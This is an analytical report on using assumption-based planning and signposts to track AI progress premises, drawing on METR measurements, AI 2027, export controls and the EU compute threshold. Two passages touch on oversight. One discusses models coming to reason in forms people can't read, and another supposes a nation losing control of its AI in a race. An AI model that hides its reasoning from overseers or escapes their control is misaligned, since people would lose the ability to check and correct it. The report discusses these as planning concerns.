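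ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Signposts should therefore depend on growth rather than on a particular horizon. Even if such an error affected only one of two readings taken a year apart, a true 6.3-fold gain would still measure at least 2.7-fold, which is above the threshold.

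Equal growth in a model's time horizon doesn't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. So going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Once a model's horizon passes 30 minutes, it may grow more slowly even if the model's abilities are improving as fast as before, which would falsely signal that the premise is failing.

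A more basic objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are contrived and that the sample of human testers is small and biased. Naam compares the horizon with data from inside AI companies and finds that models reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that estimates based on METR's measurements are 41 and 33 times as long, and that AI 2027's projection is more than 100 times as long.

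Part of the gap is because METR times people who are new to a task, while an expert in the task's field may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap. Naam's figure for OpenAI also includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

METR has started to measure what its older tasks left out. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on capabilities relevant to AI research, which they say are also getting harder to measure. The update included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for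 new tests of AI useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results bear on the paradigm premise because reinforcement learning is hardest to apply where software can't check the answer. If scores on such tasks stayed near zero through 2027 while coding kept improving, that would be stronger evidence against the premise than a small slowdown in time-horizon growth. One set of results isn't a trend, so for now they are mainly a starting point.

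### When a score depends on the test software

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. In March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1 percent. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 percent with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. On the same day, the model scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

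Whether a signpost with a threshold of 90 percent had appeared would thus have depended on the harness. The foundation uses the lower score to compare the model with others. This makes sense for tracking a trend, but the higher score may matter more to someone who wants to know what OpenAI's customers can do with the model. Planners have to specify the harness along with the threshold, or they will be tempted to choose whichever score they prefer.

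Other tests are also nearing the limit of what they can measure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for Astra is already 15 to 40 minutes, although few of their tasks were still too hard for it. This is relevant to another premise in AI 2027, that models will come to do much of their reasoning in a form people can't read.

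### Compute that companies don't disclose

OpenAI withheld the training compute of GPT-4 in 2023, and outsiders have at best rough estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. Without disclosed figures, they can't tell how much of a model's improvement comes from more compute and how much from better methods, or directly test a premise about the growth of the largest training runs. The compute premise in AI 2027 is easier to track because chipmakers publish audited sales.

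OpenAI has offered a partial substitute. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that the company published the improvement over time in its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text. OpenAI also called on others to do the same and proposed using the measure to pace AI development. Perplexity shows the result of pre-training but not how much compute was used, and it leaves out reinforcement learning.

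The missing data matter for a current dispute over what caused Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR examined the company's internal records, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its finding that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Both could be right, since companies also spend money on experiments and staff, but nobody outside the company can settle the question without the records.

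### What laboratories report about themselves

The paradigm premise is about automating AI research, so the most direct measure would be the share of research that AI does. The laboratories produce most of the figures on this themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that runs finished models. OpenAI argues that laboratories should be required to track and report such indicators.

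*METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes from an outside group that had much better access. It found that scores on the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from an earlier 1.7. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

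Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details would show others how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement.

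Anthropic's early warning threshold shows how hard it is to read a signpost when the result is close to the line. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of the report had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. *METR's Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A result this close needs outside review when the company interpreting it is also the one that would have to act on it.

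Experiments can reduce the dependence on self-reports. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes one in which every participant had the same task, making a training script run faster, and was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task, and it didn't compare working with AI to working without it. But other groups could repeat it every few months without access to a company's records.

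METR produces or checks much of this evidence, so planners also depend on one small organisation. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes it as a 30-person non-profit that is funded mainly by philanthropy and receives free computing credits, but no money, from the large AI companies. A government that relied on METR's measurements would be wise to pay for a second set of measurements from people who use different tasks.

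### How the AI 2027 team keeps score

The closest thing to public monitoring of a scenario's signposts is the AI 2027 team's grading of its own forecast. In mid-2026, the team found that progress was at about 70–90 percent of the predicted pace. If that pace is counted from the scenario's publication in April 2025 and continues, the superhuman coder predicted for March 2027 would arrive between about May and December 2027.

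An overall grade is useful for updating dates but can hide a failing premise. If revenue grew faster than predicted and task lengths grew more slowly, the average could stay near 80 percent even though the paradigm premise was failing. ABP would require a separate grade for each premise and a threshold at which the team would change its mind about that premise.

The team's organisation, the AI Futures Project, updated its timelines again after METR's November report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi explains that the milestones under discussion include AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do all digital tasks. Zvi puts the chance of the first in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. These milestones are clear forecasting targets but poor signposts, because a planner who waits for either has no time left to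 prepare.

Depending on the measure, AI 2027 now looks either too slow or far too fast. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's finding of a roughly twofold acceleration as several months ahead of the scenario, whereas Naam's data on real tasks put models far behind it. These findings could be compatible if AI helps researchers greatly but cannot replace them, which is how METR describes work at Anthropic. In that case AI could speed up progress for some time before it automates research. Zvi advises against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and against plans with no fallback if the crucial events come later.

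## What can be done before a premise fails?

Planners who know that an assumption is vulnerable can try to influence whether it fails (shaping, step 4), prepare for its failure (hedging, step 5), or both. Shaping requires knowing what could break the assumption, how much control planners have over it, and whether they would mind if it broke. Hedging requires planning again as though the assumption had already failed.

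Dewar and colleagues explain hedging with a picnic that rain might spoil. The hosts can clear a space indoors, decide who will carry what and put the barbecue under the eaves. These are hedging actions because they have to happen before it rains, while carrying the tables inside can wait. They don't affect the weather, and they make sense even if the hosts would rather stay indoors, whereas a shaping action always reflects a preference about what should happen.

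People usually want their assumptions to hold because they have invested in them, but sometimes they want one to fail. In one of Dewar and colleagues' examples, military planners expect the enemy to advance along a certain route, then prepare so well for a second route that they would rather the enemy took that one, so they try to make it look attractive. An AI safety organisation could also want the compute premise to fail, since slower growth in chips would give it more time.

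Whether an action counts as shaping or hedging also depends on how planners word the assumption. Shell, worried that oil prices might collapse, began research on a cleaner, high-performance petrol that it could sell for more. Dewar and colleagues call this a shaping action. The research would help keep the price of Shell's petrol high but would not support the price of oil, so it is a hedge if the assumption is "Oil prices will stay high".

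### When does an action have to start?

Few organisations have the resources to take every action at once. Dewar and colleagues suggest asking how soon the assumption could fail, how well planners can foresee the failure, and how long the action needs to take effect. Their decision tree, the warning-time logic tree, uses the answers to reach one of four outcomes.

| Will there be a warning? | Is there enough time? | What to do |
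|---|---|---|
| Yes | The warning comes early enough to complete the action | Wait for the signpost |
| Yes | The warning comes too late | Consider starting now |
| No | The action still helps if it starts after the failure | Wait for the failure |
| No | The action would come too late | Consider starting now |

Suppose a government plans a programme to help hospitals and water companies defend themselves against AI-assisted cyberattacks, in case the cost premise fails and many groups can afford powerful AI. The programme takes 18 months to have an effect, but the signpost appears only nine months before the premise fails. If the government waits for the signpost, hospitals and water companies will be exposed for nine months after the premise fails, so the programme should start now.

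The tree uses only the last two of the three answers, but the first can matter too. If the premise can't plausibly fail for 36 months, the signpost will appear in month 27 at the earliest, and the programme has to start by month 18. The government still can't wait for the signpost, but it can spend its money on something else for the first year and a half. It has no such grace period for a failure that could happen any day, such as a war that stops chip exports from Taiwan.

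Planners can also split a slow hedge into stages. If the first nine months of the programme go to drafting rules, hiring staff and choosing suppliers, the government can do that cheap part now and leave the expensive part until the signpost appears. It then needs only nine months after the warning to finish. This leaves no margin if the signpost appears late or never appears.

Budget rules can delay a hedge that needs new money. In the Army's planning system, new plans could not affect the budget for the next two years, so an 18-month programme that needed new money would take three and a half years. AI 2027 came out 32 months before the date at which its fictional company has superhuman AI. If an agency with the Army's budget rules had accepted the scenario in full on the day of publication, new money would have arrived after 24 months, leaving eight months for any hedge that depended on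 it. The 18-month programme would have finished ten months after the scenario's date for superhuman AI.

Shaping actions usually have to start immediately. An army that relies on a technology can't wait for an enemy to demonstrate a countermeasure before it starts working on a response. But some shaping actions can backfire if they come too early. Dewar and colleagues suggest that diplomatic recognition of Latvia could help break up the Soviet Union, but think it might have been counterproductive before events such as the fall of the Berlin Wall.

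### The same premise in different plans

The table applies steps 4 and 5 to the three premises from AI 2027. The entries are examples of what each organisation could do, assuming a government that wants the premises to hold.

| Premise | Whose plan | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm: language models trained further by reinforcement learning will automate AI research | Government | Pay for better ways to grade work that software can't check | Fund research on other ways of building AI |
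| Paradigm | Safety organisation | Persuade developers to keep building models whose reasoning people can read | Develop safety methods that would also work on other kinds of AI |
| Compute: the world's stock of AI chips will keep growing 2.25-fold a year | Government | Speed up permits for power plants and data centres | Make energy plans that still work if data centres need less electricity |
| Compute | Developer | Sign long-term contracts that let chipmakers expand | Look for methods that need less compute |
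| Cost: only a few companies and states can afford a leading system | Government | Restrict exports of advanced chips and help companies protect their models from theft | Strengthen defences against cyber and biological attacks by small groups |
| Cost | Developer | Stop outsiders from collecting enough output to train a copy | Build products that stay profitable when rivals' models are as good |

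If growth in chips slowed sharply, a developer that had borrowed against future revenue could go bankrupt, and an electricity company could be left with power plants it didn't need. A safety organisation would probably welcome the slowdown but might still need a hedge, because its donors could lose interest in AI at the same time as investors.

One organisation's hedge can undermine a premise of another's plan. For example, a developer that fears a chip shortage will look for ways to train models with less compute. If those methods leak, newcomers can use them too, which weakens a government's assumption that AI will stay expensive. Planners who list only their own actions will miss such effects.

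### Preparing for a different kind of AI

The clearest hedge for the paradigm premise is to support several routes to AGI at once, as RAND's 2025 report *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* recommends. The RAND researchers doubted that ever-larger language models would lead to AGI, according to *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI*, a 2025 article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. They argued that the models are often confidently wrong and fail when someone rephrases a simple problem, which suggests that they have memorised answers instead of reasoning. They also expected shortages of good training text and affordable energy. The alternatives they wanted the United States to support in its race with China range from neural networks with physics built in to computing inspired by the brain.

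Language models have improved very quickly on both METR's and Epoch AI's measures since RAND recommended hedging against the failure of the paradigm premise in April 2025, so the premise now looks stronger. But a hedge can be worth its cost even if the failure is unlikely. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that another approach overtakes language models, a 50 percent chance that the portfolio includes that approach, and a $50 billion benefit from having a head start in it. The portfolio is then worth up to 0.2 × 0.5 × $50 billion = $5 billion. The 50 percent estimate is the most worrying because nobody knows which alternative would win, which is a reason to fund many small projects rather than one large one.

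Under the warning-time tree, this research has to start before a signpost appears, because a signpost for the paradigm premise might come only a year before the premise fails, and a new approach to AI usually needs many years of work. Funding alternatives also makes it somewhat more likely that one of them replaces language models, so the portfolio isn't purely a hedge. A government that wants to lead in AI of any kind may not mind that, but a company that has spent billions on language models probably would.

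Anyone replanning for this failure also has to decide what the world would look like, since it would not simply return to how it was before AI. AEI quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who thought that even if AI had stopped improving in spring 2025, professions such as medicine, law and education would have faced a decade of major change as people learned to use it. The article suggests that American growth of about 3 percent a year is plausible without AGI, compared with official long-run forecasts of less than 2 percent. A plan for a stalled paradigm would therefore still need policies for jobs and misuse, but it could allow more time for them.

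### Eight worlds and a base case

Two essays in *Foreign Affairs* argue that governments should prepare for several technical futures. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) describe how events overturned the plans of three American presidents. The September 11 attacks ended George W. Bush's hope of reducing commitments abroad, the Arab uprisings drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted Joe Biden's attempt to concentrate on China. Policymakers could see many of the trends behind these events but had mostly not planned for the worst forms they might take. Chorev and Predd expect AI to cause similar surprises this decade, perhaps within the current presidential term, and want officials to identify practical steps to take now.

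The paper's examples are all cases in which a crisis did happen, so they can't show how much governments would waste on preparing for crises that never come. Its argument is closer to assumption-based planning than its title suggests, because it recommends strategies that can adapt whether AI progresses quickly or slowly, while "Assume the worst" sounds like advice to plan for a single worst case.

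In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the government, argue that every confident AI policy depends on hidden assumptions. They use three questions to identify them. Will AI progress towards superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", with impressive but uneven abilities that stop improving for a while? Is it easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough? Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or does it plan to imitate? Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

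| AI progress | Catching up | Is China racing? | What they suggest for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls as far as possible, work with China against loss of control |
| Superintelligence | Hard | No | Protect the lead, allow time for safety, share access with allies |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Keep racing for defensive reasons and build resilience against AI-enabled attacks |
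| Superintelligence | Easy | No | Decide how to use a brief lead, for example to strengthen defences |
| Bounded | Hard | Yes | Invest for the long term, adopt AI quickly, keep export controls |
| Bounded | Hard | No | Use the comfortable lead to make AI safe and spread its benefits |
| Bounded | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad and consider making safe versions open |
| Bounded | Easy | No | Compete over who supplies the world's AI infrastructure, as with 5G |

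The first question roughly corresponds to the paradigm premise and the second to the cost premise. None of the questions is specifically about growth in compute. Segal gives it more prominence in *The AI Balance of Power*, arguing that AI's effect on geopolitics depends on whether models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power.

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to take the world they think most likely as a base case, test each policy against it, and then identify which policies work in several worlds, which can be reversed, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of movement on each of the three questions and update the odds. The essay covers most of ABP's steps without using the name, but it gives no thresholds for the signs.

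The base case is less likely to be right than it sounds. If officials are 60 percent confident in each of their three answers, and the answers are independent, the base case has only a 22 percent chance of being right. They would need to be 79 percent confident in each answer for it to have about an even chance. But the answers aren't independent. Sullivan and Feldman note that China's decision to race will depend partly on how hard it thinks catching up is. This dependence could make some combinations of answers much more likely than others, but nobody has reliable numbers for it.

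Sullivan and Feldman also want a plan ready for each of the eight worlds, which is more than ABP requires. An ABP planner would write a rough plan for each world and keep only the actions that have to start now. Some of these actions would appear in most of the plans. Sullivan and Feldman mention energy, skilled people, manufacturing and basic research, including research on new approaches to AI.

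### Chip export controls as a shaping action

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has changed the rules several times. These controls are a shaping action that affects two premises, because they reduce the compute available to Chinese developers and make a leading system more expensive for them to build. They don't directly reduce the world's chip production, so AI 2027's compute premise could hold even if the controls worked perfectly.

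How useful the controls are depends on which other premises hold. If catching up is hard, Sullivan and Feldman consider them valuable with or without superintelligence, though without it officials would have to make sure the controls don't also slow the spread of American systems. If catching up is easy because China can make good chips of its own, the controls are nearly useless. If it is easy because China can steal models, train copies on their output or learn new algorithms, the controls can still delay it somewhat. In a race to supply the world with AI that is easy to copy, they may even harm the United States.

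An official deciding on the chip controls can therefore use a narrower signpost than "China is catching up". Large numbers of competitive Chinese chips would be a reason to give up the controls and compete in other ways. A good Chinese model trained on an American model's output would be a reason to protect that output better, but it wouldn't show that the controls had failed.

### When one action undermines another

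A hedge can weaken a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues give the example of meeting a wild animal, where the right shaping action is to stand still and look fierce. Backing away to get a head start, as a hedge, may provoke an attack. They suggest keeping such hedges secret, or not starting them until a signpost shows that the shaping action is failing.

Preparing openly for a premise to fail could make it more likely to fail. If the American government openly prepared for a world in which anyone can build powerful AI, allies might conclude that it no longer believed in export controls and stop enforcing them. If a developer announced plans for a collapse in investment, it could frighten the investors whose money the compute premise depends on. Neither a listed company nor a democratic government can keep large hedges secret for long, so it helps to choose measures that have another obvious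 purpose. Hospitals need protection from cyberattacks anyway, for example, so improving it would reveal little about the government's confidence in its export controls.

Some hedges support shaping instead. For example, if good defences make AI-assisted attacks less likely to succeed, fewer groups have a reason to pay for such attacks. The objection is a good reason to check each hedge for side effects, but not a reason to go without hedges.

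Shaping is harder when other countries are planning too. American export controls are meant to protect an American premise, but they break a Chinese planner's premise about access to chips. The natural Chinese hedge is to build a domestic chip industry, which would break the American premise if it succeeded. Planners can account for this by treating the likely reaction to each shaping action as a new element of change and repeating step 2.

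RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two captured criminals must each choose whether to betray the other, to introduce the competition between countries. To use invented numbers, suppose two countries each get 3 if both hold back on AGI and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever the other does, each country does better by racing, so both race and get 2, though both would prefer 3.

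The result depends on the premise that winning the race is worthwhile. If a country that raced alone would probably lose control of its AI, its payoff might be 2 instead of 4. Holding back would then be the best response to a rival that held back, but it would be hard to trust the rival to do so. Sullivan and Feldman think an agreement between the United States and China to hold back would be fragile, because neither trusts the other and compliance is hard to verify. They also think it could become more viable if both countries saw that superintelligence might spread to terrorists.

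Other strategists consider the competition itself a danger. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts ask whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), Predd, Baker and colleagues argue that humanity needs a global security architecture that keeps relations between competitors stable enough for people to learn to live with AI. A shaping action can therefore achieve its aim and still leave everyone worse off.

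### A compute threshold that can change

The European Union's AI Act contains a hedge against technical change. The act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk". Regulators presume that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The rule depends on the premise that training compute is a good indicator of what a model can do.

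The legislators expected this premise to weaken. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still has the original threshold, but it requires the European Commission to amend it when necessary, for reasons such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

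The threshold can go out of date in two opposite ways. If the compute used for leading models grows 5-fold a year, the largest training runs of 2026 are 125 times as large as those of 2023, and the threshold covers many ordinary models instead of a few exceptional ones. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, an ability that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2023 takes only about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> in 2026, far below the threshold. Regulators should therefore raise the threshold if they want to supervise only the leading models, but lower it if they are worried about a particular dangerous ability, so no single number can serve both purposes for long.

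Political pressure has mostly been for raising the threshold. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that policymakers began to consider a change after the Chinese company DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that by that summer France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption.

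The Commission was slow to use its power. In October 2025 its research centre published a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues that proposed regular reviews of the threshold (*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). An internal note listed such a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The delay has become more serious since August, when the Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect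 AI models, block market access*, 2026).

California has a weaker version of this hedge. Its frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. As enacted, it requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

### Deciding in advance when to switch

A power to amend a threshold is more useful if officials have already agreed when to use it and what to do next. Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a planning method that Dutch researchers developed for water management, is designed to help planners decide both in advance. Planners estimate the conditions under which each policy will stop being good enough, which they call its tipping point. They then map the policies that could replace it at that point. Finally, they choose an initial policy and set triggers for preparing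 the next one.

A trigger must come early enough before the tipping point to leave time to prepare the next policy. If a flood barrier protects a city until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and a larger one takes 15 years to build, the city must start building at least 15 years before the sea reaches that level. The plan depends on how far the sea has risen, so it remains usable if the sea rises faster or more slowly than expected. ABP similarly ties actions to assumptions, but it doesn't require planners to work out a sequence of policies.

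Planners could apply the method to a rule that requires monitoring of large training runs. Suppose that building a dangerous model takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, and that governments can't monitor runs below 10<sup>24</sup> because there are too many of them. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rule will stop working in about 4.2 years. If the policy that replaces it takes three years to prepare, work has to start in about 14 months, when building a dangerous model will take 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

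If efficiency improves sixfold a year instead, the rule will stop working in about 2.6 years, too soon for a replacement that takes three years to introduce. Both rates are well within the range of estimates of algorithmic progress, so a government in this position would have to begin now or find a replacement that it can introduce faster.

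## Would the method have caught premises that have already failed?

No known study of AI futures used ABP before 2025, so there are no old signposts to check against what happened. A rougher test is to take a premise that has since failed, read what forecasters wrote beforehand, and work out when a signpost written by ABP's rules would have appeared. Two of the premises in the table failed, at least in part. The last premise in the table seemed to be failing in late 2024 but held.

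| Premise | First public warning | What happened | Lead time a signpost could have given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better models need ever-larger training runs | April 2023, or June 2024 for the specific cause | OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 (August 2025) with less compute than GPT-4.5 | About 11 months |
| Only a few rich companies can match the leaders | May 2023 | The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 | A month at most |
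| The best models will keep improving | Late 2024 | They kept improving quickly | None needed, but a badly worded signpost would have raised a false alarm |

### From larger training runs to longer reasoning

British officials wrote the first edition of their AI scenarios for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) lists continued improvement in leading models among the "more certain" drivers of change, because "bigger models have, in general, been more capable". Industry experts expected the next models to use ten times as much compute. Some experts worried about shortages of chips or data, but did not see them as an immediate problem.

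In "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", an essay in his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "each new model requires a giant new cluster". He expected a single training cluster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT as for the one before, but GPT-5 broke that pattern. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> operations to stay on trend. Epoch AI's very rough estimate is that it used a fifteenth of that.

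Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in training methods. Until about September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then they learned to use post-training to make models reason at length before answering. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that takes $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training give equal performance, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million.

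OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead at coding.

One warning came in 2021, when a researcher named Jones showed that a small program could play the board game Hex as well as a much larger one if it used more compute during play. About 16 times as much compute during play made up for a tenfold cut in training compute. Another came in April 2023, when *Wired* ran an article headlined "OpenAI's CEO Says the Age of Giant AI Models Is Already Over". But OpenAI then built GPT-4.5 with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, so anyone who had acted on the headline at once would have been too early.

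Aschenbrenner came closest. In the *From GPT-4 to AGI* chapter of Situational Awareness, he cited Jones and described a "test-time compute overhang", meaning that models could do much more if they learned to think for longer. He estimated that using millions of tokens on a problem instead of hundreds might help as much as a 1,000-fold larger training run. Three months before o1, he suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach models to do this. He even thought the underlying models might not have to be much better than GPT-4. But he treated longer reasoning as an addition to giant training runs, and his spending forecast didn't allow for a flagship model that needed a smaller run.

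Whether a signpost would have helped depends on what the planner watched. A planner who made the obvious choice and watched the quantity in the premise, the training compute of the best models, would have seen the signpost too late. OpenAI doesn't publish the figure, and Epoch AI's analysis came out seven weeks after GPT-5.

ABP's rules lead to a better signpost, since planners must first ask what could break the premise. If they had answered "models that think for longer", the signpost would have been a model that clearly beats its rivals by doing so. o1-preview was such a model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a test built from unusual machine-learning problems, and finds that o1-preview and later reasoning models "completely eclipsed" the best Claude models of mid-2024. A planner watching for this signpost would have seen it 11 months before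 GPT-5.

Planners can also correctly predict that a premise will fail but be wrong about why. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from before GPT-5's release, predicted a slowdown because of limits on spending, land and energy. A planner who agreed would have used building permits and power supplies as signposts. These would have given no warning, because companies kept building data centres while they trained smaller models in them.

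The failure may also have been temporary. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because developers were increasing post-training so quickly. If post-training compute starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, it matches pre-training after eight months, and from then on scaling it up takes as much compute as scaling up pre-training. A planner should therefore have treated the signpost as a reason to prepare for smaller training runs without assuming that large ones were over.

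Few storylines would have changed much, because AI kept improving in another way. This shift mattered more for plans that use training compute to measure danger, as the EU's threshold does.

### DeepSeek and the cost of catching up

The same texts assumed that leading AI development would stay limited to a few organizations. GO-Science expected a select group of laboratories to keep building the leading models, because academics and open-source developers couldn't raise as much money. Aschenbrenner thought that open source would "have a much harder time competing" now that companies had stopped publishing their best methods.

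RAND researchers consulted experts on the prospects of individual countries. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) reports a consensus that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, a month later. Anyone could download both. The cost of V3, which DeepSeek put at about $5.6 million, attracted the most attention. That figure covered the final training run at an assumed rental price for the chips. It left out earlier research and experiments, which can cost far more.

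According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training that year, so a final run of $200 million would be 4 percent of the total. If DeepSeek's final run made up the same share, developing V3 would have taken about $140 million of compute. This is only an illustration, because DeepSeek may have needed fewer experiments, but even $140 million is small compared with OpenAI's $5 billion.

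Estimates of training compute avoid part of the problem. Analysts can compare them with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 142. The version of R1 that DeepSeek released three months later also scores 142, although Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used only about 12 percent as much compute to train it.

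The signpost for AI 2027's cost premise requires two newcomers to match a leading model within nine months for less than 10 percent of its training cost. If compute is a fair guide to cost, R1 narrowly missed this threshold. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot easily met it. K2.5 used about 1 percent of the compute of xAI's Grok 4, released less than seven months earlier, and scored slightly higher. But Epoch AI labels its estimate of Grok 4's compute speculative, and xAI seems to have used far more compute than others needed for similar results.

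The first public warning about the cost premise came in May 2023, when a leaked memo, supposedly by a senior engineer at Google DeepMind, argued that open models were quickly catching up with closed ones. GO-Science mentions the memo and treats the future of open models as uncertain, although it lists the dominance of a few companies among its more certain drivers. R1 appeared 20 months after the memo and three months before GO-Science published the scenarios.

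Pavel and colleagues took the possibility of a Chinese advance more seriously than their experts did. In one of their 2023 scenarios, "Chinese Surprise", China makes a breakthrough that foreign policymakers had consistently played down. This supports ABP's rule that planners should include what is plausible, not only what they expect.

But the breakthrough in the scenario comes from Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with vast government funding and computing power. An intelligence agency that drew its signposts from this scenario would have watched the wrong organisations, whereas Shell's planners had more success with their list of names in Moscow. The agency would also have looked for large clusters, when the surprise was how little compute DeepSeek had used.

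The most natural signpost for the cost premise is how long open models take to match closed ones. It would have given no warning, because the lag can't be measured until an open model catches up. On WeirdML, Meta's open Llama-3-405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. o1-preview was the next new thing for open developers to match, and R1 followed it after four months, though it didn't fully catch up. V3 would have been an earlier sign, but it came only a month before R1, so any hedge that takes longer than a month had to start before V3 to be ready by R1.

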